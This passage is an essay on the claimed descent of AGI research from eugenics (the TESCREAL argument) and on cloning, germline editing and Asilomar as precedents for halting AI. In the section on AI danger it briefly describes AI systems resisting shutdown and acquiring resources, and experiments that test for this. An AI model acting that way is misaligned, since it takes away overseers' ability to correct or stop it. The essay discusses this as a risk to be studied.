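Some historians, notably Nils Roll-Hansen, still give science more of the credit, and the British case offers them some support. Opponents there used Punnett's figures in pamphlets and debates before the sterilisation bill reached Parliament, and the bill failed. No one can say how many votes the figures changed. But the British were deciding whether to start a programme, and the argument that sterilisation was futile probably had a better chance there than in Sweden or California, where institutions already relied on sterilisation to discharge inmates.

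## The claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics

Some of the scientists who went on defending eugenics after 1945 also hoped that humanity would one day remake itself by other means. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the people now trying to build AGI are their heirs. They set out the case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven movements that, in their view, drive the pursuit of AGI:

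| Movement | Central idea | People associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | Julian Huxley, Max More, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
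| Cosmism | Human and artificial minds should spread into space and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many members think AI is the most important thing to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority, and in the strong version it outweighs almost everything else | Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves |

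Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, goes through the argument, which comes down to five steps:

1. Eugenics came in two waves. The first ran from Galton to the 1970s and tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation, by private choice instead of state order.
2. Transhumanism belongs to this tradition because eugenicists developed it, and the other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism.
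3. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the main AGI laboratories.
4. The prejudices of the first wave survive in the movements, above all its preoccupation with IQ.
5. The project does harm. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and building one uses enormous resources, exploits workers and concentrates power.

Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money, and they accept that many AI researchers have never heard of these movements. The first four steps of their argument are historical, while the fifth is about engineering and politics, so a reader could accept either part without the other.

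### From Huxley to the laboratories

Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, which proposed that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and an article from the University of Fribourg notes that he never stopped promoting eugenics. In 1962 he was a leading figure at "Man and His Future", a London symposium on what biology might do to humanity.

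The essay contains less eugenics than Huxley's career would lead readers to expect. It is mostly about creating a better social environment in which people could develop their abilities, though Huxley also asked for a population policy that put the quality of people before their quantity. His other writings make clear that he wanted to improve heredity too.

Huxley is harder to connect with the modern movement. Max More and a colleague founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised transhumanist group, in 1988, 31 years after the essay and 13 years after Huxley's death. No published evidence shows money or staff passing from one to the other, so the connection has to be one of ideas. Transhumanists do acknowledge it. Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, included Huxley among the movement's forerunners in a 2005 history. But people often choose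 their forerunners after forming their views, and Bostrom's list also goes back through the Enlightenment to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*.

James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh responded to an earlier version of the argument in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that transhumanism owes much to the Enlightenment and to left-wing thinkers who expected science to free people from drudgery and disease, and that Gebru and Torres omit this history. That is a fair criticism of a genealogy that traces seven movements to a single root. But these other roots don't rule out a link to eugenics, because the two traditions overlapped. J. B. S. Haldane, whose 1923 book *Daedalus* imagined growing babies outside the womb, belonged to both.

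A bigger difficulty is that computer scientists wanted human-level AI before Huxley wrote his essay. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, written in 1955, gave the field its name and set the goal of making machines do things that only people could then do. Gebru and Torres know this. According to the timeline in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an unofficial digest of their paper, they answer that early promises failed, researchers avoided the goal for decades, and transhumanists then revived it. Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, said he wanted "transhuman AGI", and Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to him, co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010. This supports the claim that transhumanists made an older scientific goal popular again, which is narrower than the claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics.

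The evidence on money and people is strong for the laboratories' early years. According to Globaia, the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded to work on superintelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder of effective altruism, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year or so, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the best-known effective altruist donor and was later convicted of fraud.

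Some of the connections are much looser. Globaia lists $5.16 million in funding from Open Philanthropy to Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

Commercial investment soon exceeded these sums. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was nearly six times the total of the amounts above, even counting the 2015 pledges in full. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies keep talking about AGI because the promise to transform society is central to their pitch to investors. A company can make that pitch without any interest in transhumanism. So the movements help explain why these laboratories exist, but they explain much less of why the race continues.

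### Do the seven movements belong together?

The most common objection to the acronym TESCREAL is that the people it groups together want opposite things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Effective accelerationists, whom Gebru and Torres treat as a variant of the same bundle, want AI developed as fast as possible. Many effective altruists spend their time and money on malaria or factory farming and have no particular view about AGI. Ozy Brennan, a writer who knows these communities well, asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative.

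Torres replies that the two camps disagree about the risk of getting there but want the same future, in which superintelligent machines bring abundance and our descendants spread through space. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), quotes an article in which Torres writes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." Gebru and Torres also point out that people who warn that AGI might cause extinction have often gone on to try to build it. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, and founded xAI about three months later.

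This answer works if the question is what kind of future these people hope for. It doesn't help much with governance, where the main question is whether to speed up, slow down or stop, because the label groups people who would ban AGI with people who would prohibit such a ban. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who share many of Gebru and Torres's values, also notice this problem in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They classify the many definitions of AGI and the values behind them, and warn that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

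The label can also lead to misreadings. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Marc Andreessen's case for faster AI as a longtermist obligation. Andreessen argued that slowing AI down leads to deaths it could have prevented, and that allowing those deaths is "a form of murder". But he was referring to deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now, so one can reject his argument without having any opinion about the far future. Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, as Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though he may well have been teasing his critics.

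### The evidence of prejudice

Much of the evidence for the fourth step concerns Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject. As a student in about 1996, he wrote in an email to the Extropians' mailing list that black people are less intelligent than white people. He phrased the claim more crudely, said he thought it was true, and used a racial slur to show how listeners would take such a statement.

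In January 2023 he posted the text with an apology, because he had heard that somebody was searching the old archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured some uses of genetic screening by parents having IVF. He also said he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability.

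Critics objected that this left the email's central claim open. They have a point, since he apologised for the slur and the hurt much more clearly than he withdrew the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words at the time. Oxford University, his employer, investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded that he did not hold racist views.

The other main evidence offered for the claim is a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Globaia reports that the paper lists "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk alongside nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligence. "Dysgenic" is the old eugenicists' word for a deterioration in inherited traits. The paper does include this entry, which repeats the eugenicists' standard worry that if clever people have fewer children over a long period, humanity might become less intelligent and more fertile. But Bostrom dismissed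 the worry within a paragraph, saying that IQ scores had in fact been rising dramatically and that evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

Eugenicists had already tested the idea. In 1937 the British psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted that differences in birth rates would lower the nation's average intelligence. When he tested children in Leicester again in 1949, 13 years after his first survey, he found a slight rise. Differences in birth rates can also change, and those that depend on schooling can close within a generation. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* gives the example of Ghana, where women who finish secondary school have two or three children on average and women without that education have about six.

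Gebru and Torres give other examples. Members of the same mailing list ranked races by intelligence in 1996. Some well-known rationalists have cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), with approval. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested scoring people by their expected long-term value. According to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, the system deducted points from a candidate with an average IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. This is disturbingly close to a eugenic ranking, although the score was meant to decide whom the Centre should cultivate and took away nobody's rights.

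This is evidence that some influential people held such attitudes. Jaiswal reports a stronger claim, that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in the community. Bad examples can't establish how common those attitudes are, because nobody has counted the members who hold other views or compared the community with, say, university departments or the rest of the technology industry.

### Definitions borrowed from IQ research

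In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. The first version cited a statement called "Mainstream Science on Intelligence" for its definition of intelligence. The definition, which is fairly bland, describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

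The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement in 1994 to defend *The Bell Curve*, which had suggested that genes might explain part of the difference in average IQ between black and white Americans. Besides defining intelligence, the statement listed the average IQs of racial groups. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers before it appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. Only 52 signed, so calling it mainstream was generous.

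A newer definition borrows from the same field more openly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and adapts human tests to measure each one in a machine. The theory is partly named after Raymond Cattell, a committed eugenicist who had predicted a fall in British intelligence. The descent here is direct, since AI researchers are using a theory that a eugenicist helped to create.

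Whether they also inherited a fault depends on what is wrong with such theories. Most of them start from a real observation, which is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single underlying factor, *g*. If test *i* depends on *g* to a degree λᵢ, and the rest of each score is independent, then the correlation between any two tests should be:

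rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Two tests with λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.6 should therefore have a correlation of 0.48. Results often fit this pattern reasonably well, and it is tempting to conclude that *g* is a real thing in the head. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall the standard objection, which is that the same statistics are compatible with other causes. Godfrey Thomson gave an example in 1916. Suppose that there is no general factor, only a great many small independent abilities, and that each test happens to draw on a random share pᵢ of them. Two tests will then correlate because some of the abilities they use are the same, and the expected correlation is:

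rᵢⱼ = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

If one test uses 64% of the abilities and the other uses 36%, the correlation is again 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Either a single general power or many small ones could produce the same statistics.

The difference matters more for machines than for people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ tests often predict how people in rich countries do at school and work, but that AI's abilities don't go together in the same way. A person who can explain a legal doctrine can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, but a language model that can explain the doctrine may not remember the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues found this unevenness in the models they tested, and they report the ten abilities separately. But they also combine them into a single percentage with equal weights, and nothing in the theory justifies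 counting memory and mathematics the same.

Definitions that owe nothing to IQ tests run into a similar problem. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a purely mathematical measure of the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game, V is the agent's expected performance in it, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected performance in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It is less neutral than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can change the ranking of agents so much that they called the measure entirely subjective.

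Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that such problems keep coming up because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval, so anyone who defines intelligence must decide which abilities deserve approval. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid care. Defining AGI by the ability to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, would mean valuing quite different things.

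### When origins matter

Rejecting an idea merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). An example from the history of eugenics is regression, the technique of predicting one quantity from another, which Galton invented while studying heredity. Medical researchers now use it to find out whether drugs work. It is sound because of proofs and results that anyone can check, none of which depend on Galton's views of the poor.

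The origin of an idea sometimes matters. If I learn that I read the time from a stopped clock, I no longer have a reason to believe it is four o'clock, although it may be. A belief that people hold only because their teachers held it becomes doubtful once the teachers turn out to have been wrong. An interest can also pass from one generation to the next. A tobacco company's research on smoking deserves suspicion because the company profits from a particular answer, but independent studies can remove that suspicion. In both cases the origin is a reason to check the claim, and the findings then replace the origin as evidence.

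According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some AI ethics researchers go further and argue that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. To reach that conclusion without committing the fallacy, they would have to identify an error or interest that alignment research inherited, and there are two serious candidates.

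The first is the idea that everyone can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) argues that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify domination by men over women, by colonisers over the people they conquered, and by white people over others. The reasoning was always much the same: the more intelligent should rule, we are more intelligent, so we should rule. Aristotle had already argued that some people were slaves by nature because they couldn't deliberate. IQ tests later turned the ranking into scores, which officials used to decide whom to sterilise.

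AI researchers have inherited the single scale, since they routinely talk about "human-level" and "superhuman" intelligence as if all intelligence could be measured along one line. In AI, however, the mistake has different victims. Eugenicists ranked people and took rights away from those at the bottom. Someone who ranks language models on a doubtful scale may misjudge what they can do, which may lead companies or governments to waste money or miss a danger. The old harm would return if an organisation ranked people by the same scale, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's test did, or treated people as worth less once machines could do their jobs.

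Cave suggests that the legacy may also distort fears about AI, because people who assume that the most intelligent should dominate will expect a superintelligence to dominate them. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that mass extinctions did not favour species with sophisticated minds, so the long-term survival value of general intelligence is far from established. This usefully corrects the assumption that more intelligence is always better, but it gives little reassurance about AGI. People want AGI for what it can do within decades, and an intelligent species that drove itself extinct would do enormous damage in the process, as well as confirming Klotz's doubts.

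The second candidate is the idea that a small group may decide for humanity. Gebru and Torres see this idea in laboratories that set out to build AGI "for the benefit of all" without consulting everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly object that when only large corporations promote their visions of AGI, whose values win depends on power, regardless of legitimacy. They want a wider public to help decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

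The comparison with eugenics is imperfect because elected legislatures passed most of the sterilisation laws, often with broad support. The majority decided what would happen to the bodies of people who had almost no say, and more ordinary democracy would not have saved them. AI laboratories lack even a legislature's support for the decision to build AGI. That is a serious objection, but it applies equally to a laboratory whose founders know nothing of Huxley and to other projects unconnected to eugenics, such as the Manhattan Project, in which a small group also made a decision for humanity.

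Gebru and Torres also suggest that longtermists inherited a willingness to sacrifice people now for the sake of future generations. They cite Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, far more than everyone now alive. They also quote his remark that a catastrophe might be a "giant massacre for man" and a "small misstep for mankind". Bostrom was distinguishing disasters from which humanity could recover from those it could not, not recommending massacres. Prominent longtermists such as MacAskill explicitly reject doing serious harm on the strength of such calculations. Still, the eugenicists' calculation had the same form, weighing certain harm to a few people now against a large, speculative benefit to the whole population later, and it went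 badly wrong. Suspicion is therefore reasonable whenever somebody asks other people to make sacrifices on this basis.

### Would AI be any less dangerous?

The arguments for taking AI risk seriously do not depend on the character of the people who first made them. One argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Researchers can test whether systems behave this way, for instance by giving a model a task, letting it discover that an operator plans to shut it down, and recording what it does. The result does not depend on the researcher's view of transhumanism.

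The worry about losing control of machines also has origins outside the bundle. Alan Turing said in 1951, six years before Huxley's essay, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was not a eugenicist, warned that if we give a machine a purpose and cannot interfere with it afterwards, we had better be sure that the purpose is the one we really want. His warning is a good short description of the alignment problem.

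The critics can fairly reply that even if the danger is real, talking about it can serve the interests of the companies that create it. DAIR accuses these companies of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their products harm marginalised people today. In 2023, for instance, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour. A laboratory that calls itself a safety organisation may find it easier to deflect questions about such work. The remedy is to ask them anyway, which would be necessary even if the risk of extinction were certain.

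*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends this criticism to race. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, "Man", as representing all human beings. On this view, AI safety promises to save humanity, but its idea of humanity doesn't really include black and other marginalised people. People in AI safety can check whether this is true of their field by looking at whose injuries they study, who decides what counts as a risk, and where the money goes. This would be more useful than re-examining Bostrom's old emails, because it would show what the field needs to change.

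### Defined tasks instead of AGI

The practical recommendation rests on an argument about testing. Engineers normally judge safety against a specification. They know what a bridge has to carry, so they can load it beyond that weight and see whether it holds. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system meant to perform any task, because nobody can list the conditions it must handle. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and help with other scientific work. It produced authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

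The argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on the claim about eugenics. Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology inspired many of the Extropians, reached a related recommendation at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that developers could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, without building a single agent with its own goals. If we judged proposals by their intellectual ancestry, we would have to suspect Drexler's version of the idea but not Gebru and Torres's.

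The argument also has weaknesses. A general-purpose system can be tested for particular uses and dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, though passing such tests can't show that it is safe in every other respect. Combining several narrow systems may also produce abilities that nobody tested for in any one of them. It may also be too late for developers to decline to build general systems. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, reports on a *Nature* commentary in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, argue that by reasonable standards artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. If they are right, following Gebru and Torres's advice would mean withdrawing or restricting products that people already use, which is much harder than not making them.

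## Eugenics, cloning and germline editing as evidence that AI can be stopped

Gebru and Torres cite eugenics to discredit the pursuit of AGI. Some people who want to stop that pursuit cite it instead as a precedent, because humanity once practised eugenics and then gave it up. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) lists human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity decided not to develop or has "chosen to cease advancing". He expanded the essay in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to limit the computation developers use to train and run AI, so that nobody builds a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

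Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had made a similar argument about a year earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have held back because of worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, genetic changes to humans, nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Eugenics isn't on her list. Another example is a vaccine against strep A. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace adds that even when nobody objects to a technology, the economic pressure to develop it is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

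Both essays dispute the belief that somebody will inevitably build any useful technology. Their examples, if they hold up, show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely. Aguirre himself says that companies and countries in a race can't stop alone, because as long as one is committed to racing, the others feel they have to race too.

### How biologists held back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks, and as far as anyone knows, they all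 complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years because no harm had appeared.

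Asilomar is a precedent for a pause, since the full moratorium lasted about seven months and ended with permission to go ahead. By 1978 researchers had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in bacteria. The pause was unusually easy to keep because the field was small, much of it depended on the same public funder, and no one was selling products yet.

Some critics of the meeting object that scientists wrote the rules for their own work. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and hardly anyone there represented the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. Other critics think the scientists overreacted. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the fears groundless.

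Human cloning became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Several European states signed a protocol against it in January 1998, and Britain banned it in 2001. Negotiations for a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although some states ban it.

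Even so, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a human being. One reason is that it would have been very dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two live ones from 79 embryos. Another reason is that few people want a clone, since most infertile couples can have a child in other ways. People held back this one use of cloning, but the technique has continued to develop, and companies now clone pets, horses and cattle.

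A European convention banned germline editing, which changes the DNA that descendants inherit, in 1997. That was 15 years before the arrival of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that made such changes cheap and fairly easy. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The edits had little medical purpose, because clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children.

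Scientists around the world condemned him, and his university dismissed him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. It had to use that charge because Chinese guidelines at the time forbade what he had done without making it a crime, though China has since criminalised it.

The episode supports both sides. The norm didn't stop a determined scientist, and several foreign colleagues who knew of his plans did not disclose them publicly. But a government that might have welcomed a lead in the field punished him, and nobody has publicly reported another such birth.

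### Pressure on the germline rule

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to make babies. Their members treat patients by editing cells that aren't passed on to children, so they had reason to fear that another scandal could damage their field.

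Entrepreneurs were moving the other way. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a conference in Berkeley the following month, where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to produce smarter and stronger children. The venue is a base for the rationalists, many of whom are among the people most worried about AI. Three start-ups were considering the work at the time: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

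Tie showed reporters around her laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry serious inherited diseases. American law bars the FDA from considering any experiment that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to change that. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London who thinks such editing may one day be acceptable, fears that the company is rushing and that a mistake would set the field back. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, suspects that such companies really aim to improve babies. Tie denies this and says she is interested only in healthy children.

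The technical obstacles to germline editing are shrinking too, although *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries forbid it by law. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which sometimes caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of the genetic code without such a cut. In 2026, teams at Cambridge and Columbia reported using it in human embryos with much less risk of damage to the chromosomes. But in some embryos only some of the cells took up the change, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere. Dietrich Egli, who led the Columbia work, compared the path to clinical use to a long stairway on which researchers had climbed a few steps.

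This weakens the precedent, or at least leaves its outcome open. Scientific bodies have rested much of their case on safety, and while editing was plainly unsafe, nobody could tell whether moral objections alone would have held it back. If editing becomes reasonably safe and countries still decline to use it, the case for restraint will be much stronger. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo told NPR she fears that clinics will start offering it in countries with looser rules. If they do, people will only have delayed germline editing until it worked.

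### Does eugenics belong on the list?

Cloning and germline editing are doubtful evidence of restraint, because neither has yet worked well enough in people to be very tempting. Eugenics has a different problem. Governments practised it for decades, and Germany stopped only because it lost the war. Aguirre's wording allows for this, because he includes technologies that humanity stopped advancing, but listing eugenics next to human cloning hides the difference.

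It's also unclear how much of eugenics humanity gave up. Democracies gave up the state's power to sterilise people, but many people still want to influence which traits children have. Companies now offer parents embryo selection by predicted IQ and height, which many earlier eugenicists would have welcomed.

Eugenics shows that societies can end an established practice even when respectable scientists and institutions support it. This precedent may be more relevant now than when Aguirre first wrote, because halting AI may now mean withdrawing products that people already use, and human cloning offers no guidance on that. But governments gave up compulsory sterilisation only after it had injured hundreds of thousands of people. Aguirre worries that superintelligence would be impossible to control, in which case nobody could learn from the damage and stop it decades later.

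### Did revulsion at eugenics make the bans possible?

People who discuss AI risk online sometimes argue that horror at Nazi eugenics created a taboo on tampering with human heredity, and that governments would have banned cloning and germline editing less readily without it. If they are right, the bans would be harder to copy for AI, because the taboo behind them required an atrocity.

Germany fits the theory well. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made both cloning and germline changes crimes, and the country's history strongly influenced the debate. Elsewhere the pattern is much weaker. The United States also had a large sterilisation programme, yet it has no federal ban on cloning and blocks germline editing through a clause in the FDA's budget that Congress has to renew. Japan kept the eugenic parts of its sterilisation law until 1996. In 2000 it made human cloning punishable by up to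 ten years in prison, but it long regulated germline editing only through guidelines. China jailed He Jiankui, although its 1994 law on maternal health had drawn accusations of eugenics from abroad.

The reasons people give today also point to several causes. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist whom Hunt interviewed, would keep the ban for now on safety grounds alone. She also fears a society like the one in the 1997 film *Gattaca*, where rich parents perfect their children and poor children can't compete. Memories of eugenics probably make that fear more vivid, and opponents can end many conversations by using the word. But people can object to dangerous experiments on children without knowing anything about sterilisation laws. At most, the evidence supports the view that revulsion at eugenics helped, more in some countries than in others.

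It may be possible to stop AI without a prior atrocity. Asilomar is the better evidence for this, because biologists stopped work over a danger that had not hurt anyone.

### Studies of restraint, and how they chose their cases

Grace's list was made up of guesses. Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at AI Impacts, then investigated three cases properly, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* sets out the lessons:

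| Case | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year in reduced warming, for $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Public opposition, bans such as Italy's, and safety rules that raised American building costs about tenfold |
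| Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | For covid, perhaps trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives, by having vaccines more than a month sooner | Medical ethics, which review boards enforce |

AI Impacts found social norms to be powerful, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would lose much more than a fine, because doctors and regulators would stop dealing with it. Scientists are especially influential while a field is young. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until 2006, when one prominent scientist broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The taboo had therefore depended on fairly few people.

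Regulators tend to be cautious, even when caution costs billions, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something good. Limits on using a technology can also slow its development, because engineers normally learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them. American nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper after about 1970, partly because companies built so few.

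There are two reasons not to make too much of these cases. First, caution probably did harm in at least two of them, so they show that societies can hold a technology back, but not that they choose the right ones to hold back. Second, AI Impacts' own biggest doubt is about who could have profited from the technologies. Giving up a benefit that would mostly have gone to other people takes little restraint. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for example, benefits everybody a little, but no company can charge them for it.

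*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, who also collected the comparisons for AI described earlier, covers a wider range of technologies. Its cases include Japan's 250-year restrictions on firearms and Edward Teller's unbuilt bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas notes that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The reasons for not pursuing a technology varied widely across his cases. Inventors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Soviet officials abandoned an early version of the internet, and French politicians' conflicts of interest helped end the development of hovertrains. Maas finds that moral concerns, treaties or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases.

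One of his examples concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing. That was a real change of direction, but the goal of building thinking machines returned before long.

All these lists leave out failed attempts at restraint, so they can't show how often restraint works. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and did not, so a technology that people tried and failed to stop can't appear on it. (Genetic engineering of humans is on the list as a plausible case that nobody there has investigated.) A list of 20 technologies that people held back would look the same whether they had tried and failed to hold back 20 others or 980 others, although the success rate would be 50%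 in the first case and 2% in the second.

Maas argues that there is also a bias in the other direction. Weapons that were proposed but never built get little mention in the historical record, if any, and historians who do notice them tend to assume they would never have worked. He may well be right, but we can't assume that forgotten successes of restraint offset the failures when we don't know how many there were of either. Nobody knows the base rate. Estimating it would require starting with technologies that people at some past date considered both valuable and dangerous, then finding out what became of all of them.

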